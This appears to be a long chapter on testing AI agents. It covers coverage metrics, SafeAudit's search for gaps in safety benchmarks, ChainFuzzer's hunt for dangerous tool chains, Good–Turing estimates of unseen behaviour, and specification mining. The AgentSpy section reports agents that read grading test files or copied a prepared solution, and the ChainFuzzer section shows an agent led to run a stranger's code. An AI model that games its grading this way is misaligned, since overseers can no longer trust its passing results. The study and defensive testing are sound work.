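Bhardwaj combines the five scores with a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, so a zero on any one measure would make the overall score zero. This is appropriate because a suite that misses one dimension entirely has a serious gap. The office agent scores 0.53 overall.

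The overall score can change without any new tests. The owner could raise it from 0.53 to 0.61 by dropping the second model from the list of supported models. It also depends on $\lambda$: with $\lambda$ at 20, state coverage would be 0.78 and the overall score 0.57, while with $\lambda$ at 100 they would be 0.26 and 0.46. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the tester needs test results to choose $\lambda$. An agent that showed exactly the expected number of states would score only $1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$ for state coverage.

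Bhardwaj also proposes that a suite with higher scores on all five measures will find at least as many faults on average, and cites the paper's experiments as support. The published results cover token use, speed and cost, but include no coverage scores. In the cost experiment, the agents passed every test, so there were no failures for coverage to predict. Given the history of code and neuron coverage, it would be unwise to assume that suites with higher coverage find more faults.

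### The denominator problem

An owner can count tools, parameters and supported models, but not feasible paths. The office agent's loop allows any tool to follow any other, so the number of possible sequences of one to ten calls is

$$5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^{10} = 12{,}207{,}030.$$

The eight observed paths are less than a ten-thousandth of 1% of the 12 million possible paths. That total is far too large to be a useful denominator, because it includes runs that no sensible request would cause, such as ten emails in a row. It is also too small in one sense, because it ignores differences in what the agent reads, writes and sends. AgentAssay can count the routes through a workflow up to a chosen length, which is useful if a developer has fixed the order of the steps. If the agent chooses its own steps in a loop, as the office agent does, the count is again 12 million.

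Its other method estimates the number of paths from how often each one turned up. If the tests showed $d$ distinct paths, of which $f_1$ appeared once and $f_2$ appeared twice, the estimate is

$$|P_{\text{est}}| \approx d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

With 8 paths, 4 of them seen once and 2 seen twice, this gives $8 + 16/4 = 12$, the figure in the table. The formula comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species live in an area from those they have caught. The estimate covers only the paths that requests like those in the tests would lead to. If all 20 tests ask for invoice totals, it doesn't account for paths the agent takes only when a user asks it to correct an invoice.

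Path coverage can also fall when a test finds something new. If the 21st test produced a ninth path, the estimated total would rise to $9 + 25/4 = 15.25$ and coverage would drop from 67% to 59%. Bhardwaj acknowledges this, but the paper contains a theorem that coverage computed from stored traces is a lower bound on the coverage further testing could reach. The proof assumes that coverage never falls, so the proof doesn't hold for path coverage.

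Statistical methods developed for fuzzing avoid the need for a coverage denominator by estimating how likely the next run is to show something new. But a tester can get a score of 100% by repeating the same few requests until every path seen has appeared at least twice, because $f_1$, the number of paths seen exactly once, is then zero.

### How SafeAudit looks for gaps in a benchmark

A different way to assess a set of tests is to ask whether its lessons protect an agent in new situations. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, do this for agent safety benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases. Their system, SafeAudit, works in four steps:

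1. A language model turns each of the benchmark's cases into a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. SafeAudit selects the rule that makes the agent safe in the most cases, then the rule that fixes most of the remaining ones, and so on. A human removes duplicates. For one of the models tested, this left between 7 and 20 rules per environment, which is a setting such as email or travel with its own tools.
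3. A language model lists 25 ways in which a series of tool calls could go wrong, and the system turns each into 20 test cases.
4. SafeAudit tries the rules in turn in the agent's instructions, reruns the remaining cases under each rule, and discards any case that a judge model considers safe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 new cases left at the end.

In one example that guides the case generator, a user asks an agent to forward the quarterly financials to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor with similar titles. The agent picks the first result and sends confidential documents to the contractor. The user did nothing wrong, and each tool worked as intended.

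The main experiment used three small models from 2024 and 12 environments, four from each of three benchmarks. The table gives each benchmark's uncovered rate, averaged over its four environments.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Everyday work, such as email and travel | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests, such as fraud and harassment | 16% | 8% | 15% |
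| ToolSafety | Misuse of outside services, such as online shops | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper reports as its headline result that benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. The average over all 36 combinations of environment and model is 31%, but the rates range from 5.6% to 78.0%, and 17 are below 20%. The paper also compares SafeAudit with two simpler methods, which generated 500 cases each. One asked a model directly for possible failures, and the other started from a fixed list of risk categories. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate of the three methods in 31 of the 36 combinations.

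### Coverage, or the reach of the rules?

The uncovered rate includes new cases that remain unsafe because the benchmark contains nothing like them, which is a gap in coverage. It also includes new cases that remain unsafe because the agent fails to apply a rule from a very similar case.

Results from stronger models suggest that the uncovered rate depends heavily on how the agent uses the rules. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, GPT-5 had uncovered rates of 6.6–13.4%, while Qwen3-32B had 27.8–46.4%. Since the benchmark was the same, the difference must come largely from the models. The team attributes GPT-5's low rates to stronger safety training and a better ability to generalise the rules. An agent that refused every request would have an uncovered rate of zero on any benchmark, even a poor one.

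Low capability can also lower the rate. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the other two models on Agent-SafetyBench, but it completed only 56–72% of harmless tasks without the rules, compared with 80–92% for the others. It may often have failed before reaching the harmful step.

The team also checked whether the leftover cases were of new kinds. GPT-5-mini classified each case by how the fault arises (for example, from out-of-date information), where in the run it occurs, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the leftover cases had a combination of these three features that the benchmark lacked. This share is better evidence of gaps than the uncovered rate, although it depends on a model's classifications. Many of the "uncovered" cases were still of a kind the benchmark already contained, and on ToolSafety only about 40–55% were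 new.

SafeAudit's published algorithm may increase the number of cases counted as uncovered because it adds each rule to the original instructions separately. A case that needs two of the benchmark's rules at once would count as uncovered, even though the benchmark supplied both.

The 500 cases are deliberately hard, because the prompt tells the generator to favour cases that resist rules and to discard those that simple rules would block. The uncovered rate is therefore not a share of any natural population of requests. In a separate test with up to 100 cases, the rate rose and then levelled off, which the team reads as a sign of progress towards broader coverage. But a percentage tends to settle as a sample grows, even if every new case shows a different unsafe behaviour.

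The judge, a small model trained for the task with an accuracy of 91.5%, is another source of error. A single mistaken verdict of "safe" permanently removes a case from the count, whereas a harmless case stays in only if the judge errs under every rule. If the judge missed 8.5% of unsafe runs at random, a case that was unsafe every time would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving 12 rules, and the reported rates would be far too low. In practice, a judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar runs, which could also keep harmless cases in the count. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the email rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, and the banking rate rose from 37.8% to 43.6%. SafeAudit still found more unsafe cases than the simpler method in all four environments that the team rechecked.

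The individual cases are more useful than the percentage. In one, the user wanted the agent to reply to an invoice email with the payment link from that email, but the agent took the link from a different, possibly malicious thread. An owner who confirms such a case by reading the trace can add it to the lower bound on what the agent can do, regardless of how many other cases the benchmark missed.

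### Files that the agent never opened

Coverage is easier to interpret when the list of items to cover is short and somebody wrote it for a purpose. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage to agents' skills. A developer-written skill is typically a folder with an instruction document and often scripts and reference material. Skill coverage is the share of these files that the agent reads, writes or runs.

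AgentSpy observes the agent from outside. It runs the agent on an isolated virtual machine and records which files, programs and network addresses the agent uses, including through any program it starts. The agent's own trace can be too coarse to show this activity. In one run, a single step of the trace contained code that connected to a publications database 35 times.

One task is to find the fabricated references in a bibliography. Its skill has 14 files and tells the agent to look up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. In three runs with GLM-5.3-flash, the agent used one file in each of the first two runs and two in the third, and every run passed all nine of the task's tests. In the third run, the agent noticed three DOIs that looked wrong, searched for the titles instead, found no clear match and declared the references fake. It was right, but the same method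 could reject a genuine paper that the searches missed.

The team ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then inspected AgentSpy's reports on these and recorded what had happened in at least one of the three runs:

| Finding | Combinations out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Reached the result without the skill's guidance | 15 |
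| Did something unrelated to the task | 16 |
| Read the test files used for grading (part of the 16) | 6 |
| Took the result from the task's prepared solution (part of the 15) | 2 |

The two researchers disagreed on only two of the 88. All six cases of reading the test files came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who looked only at test results would have counted all 88 as successes.

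Low skill coverage is a reason to inspect a run, but it may be harmless. A skill can include files for situations that the task doesn't involve, or the agent may know a better method. High coverage doesn't prove that the agent followed the skill, because an agent can open a file and ignore its instructions.

### What full coverage would establish

Suppose the office agent's tests reached every item on a list of tools, paths or files. The owner would then know that the agent can use each item under the test conditions. To conclude that no harmful behaviour remained, the owner would also need to know that the list was complete, that the agent behaves the same way each time an item comes up, and that someone had judged each run correctly.

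The assumption that runs along the same path behave alike is especially doubtful for agents. "Read a file, then send an email" is one path, whether the agent sends the total to Dana or the whole invoice list to a competitor, so a single harmless test counts as covering both. The owner could separate the two by adding recipients and file contents to the definition of a path, but the list of paths would then be endless, and no set of tests could cover it all.

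Gaps in coverage are therefore more informative than high scores. In the example of 20 tests, the owner learns little from the overall score of 0.53, but more from finding that no test used web search, one of the routes by which invoice data could leak.

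## What can fuzzing find, and how much does it leave unseen?

Coverage can show an owner where tests are missing, but somebody still has to write them, and people tend to think of ordinary requests. Fuzzing automates the work by generating many varied inputs, running the system on each one and checking for unwanted effects. It finds faults well, but it is harder to say what the owner has learned when a long campaign finds none. The most useful answer so far comes from ecology, as does AgentAssay's estimate of unseen paths.

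### The fuzzing loop

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a well-known fuzzer for ordinary software, repeats five steps:

1. Choose a seed, which is a sample input such as a valid image file.
2. Vary the seed by making random changes.
3. Run the program on the new input.
4. Keep the input as a further seed if it made the program take a new path through its code.
5. Judge the run. The test oracle is often simple, because a checking tool can make the program crash whenever it misuses memory.

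Keeping the inputs that reach something new lets the fuzzer make progress in stages. For example, files in some formats begin with a fixed number, and a program may reject any file that lacks it. Once a random change produces the right number, the fuzzer keeps that file, and many variations of it will also get past the check.

Fuzzing an agent follows the same loop, with different inputs, feedback and oracle. An input is a task, or something the agent reads while doing it, such as a web page or an email. Feedback comes from the trace, so the fuzzer might keep a task that led to a new sequence of tool calls. The oracle is the hardest part, since an agent that sends an invoice list to the wrong person doesn't crash. Testers often use another model to judge the trace, and that model makes mistakes, as SafeAudit's judge did. The same input can also produce a different trace next time, so a tester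 may need many attempts to reproduce a fault.

Agents are also slow to fuzz. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives an example in which the fuzzer AFL ran 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours, or about 1,500 per second. In 68 hours of fuzzing a set of agents, *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) made 236,000 tool calls, or about one per second. At that speed a fuzzer cannot rely on random changes to inputs and has to choose its tests carefully.

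### How ChainFuzzer searches for chains of tools

ChainFuzzer looks for faults in which data from a user or an outsider passes through an agent's tools and reaches a dangerous function. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they lead the agent to run code from a stranger.

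Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source applications, which have 50 tools each on average. Fifty tools allow more than six million sequences of four calls, so ChainFuzzer narrows the search by starting at the dangerous end and working backwards:

1. It scans each tool's source code for functions that run commands or code, request web addresses, query databases or fill in page templates. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect what such a function receives.
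2. It looks for other tools that could supply those inputs. A search tool can feed a download tool directly by returning a web address. A tool can also feed another indirectly, by saving a file that the other one later opens.
3. These rules produce some chains that no sensible task would need, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index. A language model removes them.
4. For each remaining chain, a model writes a request that should lead the agent through it. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and compares the trace with the chain. If the agent left the chain, perhaps because a file it needed didn't exist, the model repairs that part of the request. A request passes once it has worked five times in a row.
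5. ChainFuzzer sends test data along the chain and checks whether the data reaches the dangerous function. For most kinds of fault, it also checks for a visible effect.

The oracle in the last step is a program, which avoids the errors of a model acting as judge. The search produced these counts:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Tools with a dangerous function that inputs can reach | 199 |
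| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a reliable request | 2,213 |
| Confirmed faults | 365 |
| Confirmed faults that need several tools | 302 |

The faults affected 19 of the 20 applications. When Wu and colleagues switched off the search for chains, they found only 63 faults, which is also the number that need just one tool. A tester who checked each tool separately would probably have missed most of the faults that need more than one tool.

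Repairing the requests also made a large difference. When the team ran the agent ten times on each of 200 of the chains, the agent completed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the first version of the request and 95% with the repaired version. So a chain may still be possible even if the agent doesn't follow it when a tester tries it once. The 95% is a poor guide to how often the chain would occur in normal use, though, because the requests spell out the steps, and few users would do that.

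How much some of the 365 faults matter depends on where the agent runs. The harmful data came from the user in 225 faults and from outside content, such as a web page, in 140. A malicious user is a serious threat to an agent that a company runs for strangers, but matters less on a personal computer, where the user could usually run the same command directly. The faults end at 199 tools at most, so some share a dangerous tool, and one repair might remove several.

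The team manually checked a sample of 200 chains that ChainFuzzer reported and found that 183 reflected real connections between tools. The team did not measure how many genuine chains ChainFuzzer missed.

### What a find proves, and what silence proves

A confirmed fault comes with a trace, so it belongs in the lower bound on what the agent can do under the test conditions. Wu and colleagues point out that the same chain might fail on a network that blocks outgoing requests.

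Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding a fault. ChainFuzzer found nothing in one of the 20 applications. That application may be safe, or ChainFuzzer may have missed a chain, failed to lead the agent through one, or checked for the wrong effects. It doesn't check whether confidential information is sent to the wrong person, so it wouldn't report an office agent that emailed invoices to a competitor.

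People still rely on fuzzing runs that find no bugs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no limit on the remaining risk. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

Böhme discusses one reason for the lack of a rule, an old objection by the computer scientist John Rushby. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and draw conclusions about the rest because physical systems behave continuously. Software doesn't, so a test gives little reason to expect similar behaviour from an untested input, even a very similar one.

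### Testing as species discovery

To estimate what fuzzing misses, Böhme treats testing like an ecological survey. In one such survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rain forest. They found 6,144 species and must have missed others. The rare species, much more than the common ones, indicate how many they missed. If many species turned up only once, the researchers probably missed many more by chance.

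In this analogy, each run of the system is like a captured animal, and the run's behaviour class is like its species. The class might be the path the program took, for ordinary software, or the sequence of tools called, for an agent. The missing mass is the probability that the next run belongs to a class not seen in any earlier run.

Unlike path coverage, the missing mass can be estimated without counting all possible classes. It also avoids Rushby's objection, because the tester estimates only how often new inputs will produce a class not yet seen and makes no prediction about any particular untested input.

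### Deriving the Good–Turing estimate

The estimate is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Good published it in 1953, reporting on their wartime code-breaking work at Bletchley Park (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025, *Besting Good–Turing*).

To estimate the missing mass, we treat each of the $N$ runs in turn as if it had come last. That run would have shown a new class exactly when no other run showed the same class. A class that appears in only one run is called a singleton. If there are $f_1$ singletons, the share of runs that would have shown a new class is $f_1/N$, and this share is the estimate.

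The algebra confirms this. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a run shows class $c$, and suppose that the runs are independent. All $N$ runs miss the class with probability $(1-p_c)^N$, so the expected missing mass $M_N$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_N] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^N.$$

The class appears exactly once with probability $Np_c(1-p_c)^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ runs could be the one that shows it. Adding these probabilities over all classes gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by $N$ gives

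$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{N} = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{N-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{N-1}].$$

The expected share of singletons after $N$ runs therefore equals the expected missing mass after $N-1$ runs. The expected missing mass after $N$ runs is lower by at most $1/N$, which is negligible in a large campaign.

Suppose the owner of the office agent runs it 1,000 times on requests drawn from normal use, and 12 behaviour classes appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is $12/1{,}000$, or 1.2%. If the agent then handles 1,000 requests a day, the owner can expect about 12 of them to lead to behaviour outside the classes seen in testing.

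Most new behaviour is probably harmless, so the chance of harm may be far lower than 1.2%. The missing mass can be used as an upper limit on that chance if none of the 1,000 runs was harmful and any harmful run would count as a new class. As Böhme warns, this works only for harm the oracle can detect. If a judge model fails to flag a harmful email, the run is counted in a class already seen and the estimate doesn't change.

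The Good-Turing method can also estimate the probability of each class that has already appeared. Han and colleagues prove that a widely used version of the method is not optimal for this, and they present a better one. Their result concerns the estimates for all the classes together, so it is not a reason to abandon the simple estimate of the missing mass.

### How far off the estimate can be

The count of 12 singletons is partly luck, and another 1,000 runs might have produced 7 or 20. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a margin of error by combining McAllester and Schapire's work on the singleton estimate (2000) with McAllester and Ortiz's bound on how far the missing mass differs from its expected value (2003). The paper uses singletons to explain why models state falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly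 trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound states that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\left|M_N - \frac{f_1}{N}\right| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

The $1/N$ term comes from the one-run difference. The second term allows for chance variation in both the missing mass and the number of singletons. The number of singletons can't vary too much, because changing the outcome of one run changes it by at most two.

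For 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.05. With 1,000 runs, the margin is

$$0.001 + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{4.38}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.161,$$

or about 16 percentage points. The owner who saw 12 singletons can therefore be 95% confident only that the missing mass is below about 17%. The same calculation gives the second column of this table:

| Runs | Margin at 95% confidence | Limit on the root-mean-square error |
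|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 5.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 257,000 | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

The margin is wide because it holds for every possible distribution of classes. The last column comes from a result by the statistician Herbert Robbins, which Böhme cites, that the estimate's mean squared error is less than $1/N$. The error is therefore usually much smaller than the margin, but an owner who needs a guarantee has to use the margin. An owner who is worried about one behaviour, named in advance, can get a much tighter bound.

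### Unseen runs and unseen classes

A low missing mass doesn't mean that the tester has found nearly all the classes. The image library in Böhme's example shows the difference:

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Singletons | Estimated missing mass | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

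After 12 hours of fuzzing, the next input had only a 7-in-a-million chance of taking a new path, yet by the estimate more than a fifth of the paths remained unseen. Those paths were so rare that together they accounted for almost no inputs. The chance of a new path, called the missing mass, is the figure an owner needs for the next ordinary request. An owner who fears an attacker also has to worry about the rare paths, because the attacker will look for them.

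The share of paths found is the less reliable of the two estimates. It uses the same formula as AgentAssay's path coverage. After 12 hours, it implied a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, and AFL had found 5,392.

Agent owners are unlikely to reach such a low missing mass soon, because an estimate of one in a million takes at least a million runs. At the speed of ChainFuzzer's experiment, a million runs with five tool calls each would take about 60 days.

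### How finely the tester divides behaviour

The tester decides what counts as the same behaviour, and the estimate depends heavily on that decision. If the owner of the office agent groups runs by which of the five tools they used, there are at most 32 classes, and 1,000 runs may leave almost no singletons. If the owner groups runs only when their traces match word for word, nearly every run will be a singleton and the missing mass will be close to 100%. Both estimates can be accurate for their own classes. Merging classes can lower the missing mass but never raise it, so an owner can always get a low figure by merging enough of them.

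The classes therefore need to separate the outcomes that matter, and neither grouping by tools nor path coverage does this. The owner can form better classes from traces in several ways, but should choose one before looking at the results.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strongly finer classes affect such figures, though they studied motion sensors and hospital records instead of agents. They define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in a sample of size $n$:

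$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$, $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in the sample, and the last factor is 1 if that number is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, this is the missing mass. A higher threshold also includes states that appear in the sample too rarely to judge how well a system handles them.

One test started with 14 physical activities, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number of observed states to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass also rose, although the data were the same.

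Pal and colleagues' main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, both for a set of motion recordings and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. They take the match as a sign that machine-learning systems in general have this problem. But they divided the motion data more finely for this comparison than in their other tests, and a different division would have given a different figure.

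The team calculated the 95% using each state's share of the sample as its probability. This gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so the 95% is also not a Good–Turing estimate, despite the paper's subtitle. For the hospital data, the figure means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. It shows that the examples are spread thinly, but it doesn't estimate how much is missing from the sample. An agent's owner could still use the threshold of five, since a class seen once in testing is hardly better understood than one never seen.

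### Runs that depend on one another

The derivation assumes independent runs, and it is easy to break this assumption without noticing. Suppose the owner chooses 100 tasks and runs each ten times. If each task always leads to its own class, every class appears ten times. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the next new task would show a new class.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, notes in its appendix that the identity behind the estimate holds for one fixed context, which for an agent would be a single task. Combining several contexts requires a further assumption about how often each arises. The simplest solution is to draw a new task for every run, in proportion to how often such tasks occur in use.

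Runs also depend on one another if the first changes something that affects the second. For example, the office agent might save a note in its memory or overwrite the invoice list. Böhme distinguishes this dependence from ordinary randomness, which the statistics can account for. Böhme recommends restoring the system and its surroundings to exactly the same state before each test, which virtual machines make practical.

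If an agent has memory, however, resetting it means the estimate describes only an agent that has just started work. Shao and colleagues found that agents can become less safe as their memories grow. The owner could instead save copies of the agent's memory at several points during real use and start each run from a randomly chosen copy.

### Inputs unlike those in use

The missing mass describes the source of the test inputs. A fuzzer that produces strange requests may find new classes much more often than real users would, but it may also miss whole regions that users reach every day. Böhme gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, no number of runs will reveal the fault, and the estimate won't include it. Tests of an office agent have a similar gap if they never include an email from a stranger.

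For security, Böhme interprets the estimate as the chance that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and resources finds something the tester did not. This interpretation is useful, but it doesn't cover an attacker with a better method. The estimate also can't be applied to ChainFuzzer's results, because ChainFuzzer works through a list of chains rather than drawing runs at random.

### When the fuzzer adapts

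Fuzzers are effective because they keep the inputs that reach something new, but doing so changes the probability of each class as the fuzzer runs, which undermines the statistics. When a fuzzer finds a way into an unexplored region, the chance of seeing something new can jump, and an estimate made just before the jump will be too low.

Böhme measured the effect by fuzzing six programs ten times each with an extended version of AFL. After one minute, estimates of the total number of paths ranged from about a tenth to about seven times the total at 100 hours. The average error fell to within 10% in the first 12 hours for four of the programs and after 48 hours for the other two. Discoveries on the image library seemed to be levelling off before they rose suddenly between 12 and 18 hours. In one of the ten campaigns, the rise came only after about 65 hours.

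The errors shrank because the fuzzer found fewer new paths over time, and so changed its behaviour less. This is little help in testing an agent. At the speed of Böhme's first example, AFL runs almost 90,000 inputs a minute, so a campaign of 10,000 agent runs would end while the fuzzer was still changing quickly.

Ecologists have ways of correcting for surveys that concentrate on promising areas, and Böhme suggests adapting them to fuzzing. An owner can also avoid this bias by running two campaigns. The first uses an adaptive fuzzer to find as many faults as possible. The second draws its tasks at random from realistic requests, without using feedback, and supplies the singletons for the estimate.

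### Estimating how many classes remain

Some researchers have tried to estimate the number of unseen items instead of their total probability. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked how many mathematical theorems a language model can name. They gave each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and counted two names as one theorem if they led to the same page.

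The team then estimated how many new theorems would appear if they continued for 100 times as long:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but fewer of its theorems were rare, so its estimated total is lower.

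Looking so far ahead is difficult. Let $n_s$ be the number of theorems seen exactly $s$ times. The classical estimate of the new theorems in a further sample $t$ times as large is

$$t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots$$

With $t = 100$, each theorem seen twice would lower the estimate by 10,000, so a small chance variation in the counts could change the result completely. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that reduces these weights and ignores theorems seen more often than a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of eight, the weight on theorems seen once falls from 100 to less than 8, and the weight on those seen twice falls from 10,000 to about 26.

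To check the method, the team hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. The totals in the table extend to 100 times the sample, and nobody has checked predictions at that range. The 20 names in a list are also probably not independent, since a model is unlikely to name the same theorem twice in one list.

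Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature also raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Each estimate therefore describes what a model would eventually produce with one prompt and one set of settings. Another prompt might bring out theorems that the first would almost never produce.

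## What rules and models can be mined from an agent's traces?

Testing and ordinary use leave an owner with thousands of traces. Counting the classes of behaviour in them gives an estimate of how often something new will turn up, but it doesn't show how one step leads to another. Specification mining tries to recover that structure by inferring rules, or a whole model of the system, from its traces. For example, an owner might infer from the office agent's traces the rule that it always reads a file before it sends an email. The owner could use the rule to understand the agent, or set an alarm for runs that break it.

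### Early methods

In 1972 Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published k-tails, which builds a finite-state machine, a model made of states and the steps allowed between them. The method starts with a separate state for every point in every trace, then merges two states if the same sequences of up to $k$ steps follow both. Suppose the office agent sends an email sometimes after running a script and sometimes after saving a file. With $k=1$, the method merges the state after the script with the state after the save, because the next step in both cases is sending an email.

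The user has to choose $k$, and a larger $k$ makes merging harder and the machine bigger. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tried k-tails on an airline's customer-service agent. The machine had 38 states with $k=1$ and 732 with $k=2$. The larger machine could follow only 77% of the steps in new traces because it had overfitted to the old ones.

Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus named the field in their 2002 paper *Mining Specifications*. They mined rules about the order in which programs call a library, such as opening a network connection before sending data over it. They assumed that most programs use the library correctly, so a common pattern is probably a rule and a rare departure from it may be a bug.

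Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, looks for facts about values instead of order. It starts with a long list of candidates, such as "this number is never zero", and discards each one when a run contradicts it. On the office agent's traces, it might report that every email has exactly one recipient, which would hold only until somebody asked the agent to write to two people.

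### Why examples of behaviour are not enough

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can avoid such mistakes in general. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of sequences, such as all the sequences of tool calls an agent could make. A learner is any procedure that receives examples from the language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. Every sequence in the language eventually appears among the examples. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the right language.

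Gold's theorem is that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. The languages of finite-state machines form such a class.

To illustrate the proof with the office agent, suppose it reads one or more files and then sends an email. Let $L_n$ be the language in which it reads at most $n$ files, and $L_\infty$ the language in which it can read any number. We show the learner examples from $L_1$ until it names $L_1$, as it eventually must if it can learn that language. Then we add examples with two files until it names $L_2$, and so on forever. Together the examples make up $L_\infty$, but the learner never stops changing its answer. A learner that always named $L_\infty$ would be right in this case, but wrong about every agent that has a limit.

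Learning from traces is limited because they contain examples of what the agent can do but none of what it cannot do. Gold also showed that a learner given correctly labelled examples of both kinds can succeed on all the languages of finite-state machines.

The theorem became famous in a debate about how children learn to speak, and Johnson (2004) notes that people disagree about what it shows. It rules out a method that works for every language in a broad class. A learner can still succeed on a narrower class if the true language belongs to it.

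### Learning by asking questions

A learner can also do better by asking questions. Dana Angluin published an algorithm that does this, $L^*$, in 1987, and MacIver (2016) explains it in *L∗ Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata*. The algorithm needs a "minimally adequate teacher" who can say whether a given sequence belongs to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher supplies a sequence on which it fails.

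The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each beginning of a sequence and a column for each ending. Each cell records whether that beginning followed by that ending belongs to the language. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, so the learner can build a machine from the table and propose it. Each counterexample reveals at least one more state, so if the smallest correct machine has $n$ states, the learner needs at most $n$ proposals. The total work grows polynomially with the size of the machine.

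According to Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, engineers have used $L^*$ widely to design and verify systems, but scaling it up remains difficult. AI agents pose a more basic problem, because $L^*$ needs a teacher who can answer whether a given sequence is possible, and nobody can do that for an agent. A tester chooses the request and the tool results, but the agent chooses the calls. Its runs give only a lower bound on what it can do, so they can never show that a sequence is impossible.

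No one can say whether a proposed machine matches the agent exactly. For ordinary systems, engineers instead use conformance testing, which compares the machine with the real system on a finite set of inputs. A method from the 1970s assumes that the system is deterministic, can be reset, and has at most $m$ states, while the proposed machine has $n$. It takes the system to each known state, applies every sequence of up to $m-n+1$ inputs, and then applies further inputs that tell the known states apart. If these assumptions hold and the system passes every test, it behaves exactly like the proposed machine on input sequences of any length.

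Few other kinds of testing offer so strong a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on $m$. With $k$ possible inputs, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to $k^{m-n+1}$, so with five inputs, each extra state the system might have multiplies the number of tests by about five. An agent's state includes all the text in its context, so nobody can put a useful limit on the number of states. Agents are also rarely deterministic.

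### Building a machine by hand

Cho and colleagues accept Gold's limit and try to recover only which step directly follows which. This problem is easier because a fixed list of steps has finitely many such pairs, and the learner needs to see each pair only once.

Their method can be worked through by hand on five runs of the office agent:

| Runs | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | read → search → script → write → email |
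| 3 and 4 | read → script → email |
| 5 | read → email |

1. Map each message to a symbol. A fixed rule replaces the message with a short label, such as the name of the tool. The full method also labels users' messages and tool results, which this example leaves out.
2. Build a prefix tree. Traces share a branch for as long as they agree and split where they differ. The five runs give a tree with nine states, including the start.
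3. Merge states by last activity. All the states that the agent enters by the same step become one. The tree has two "script" states and three "email" states, so the merge leaves six states, one for the start and one for each tool.
4. Drop any transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The merged machine has these transitions:

| Transition | Times seen | Kept |
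|---|---|---|
| start → read | 5 | Yes |
| read → search | 2 | Yes |
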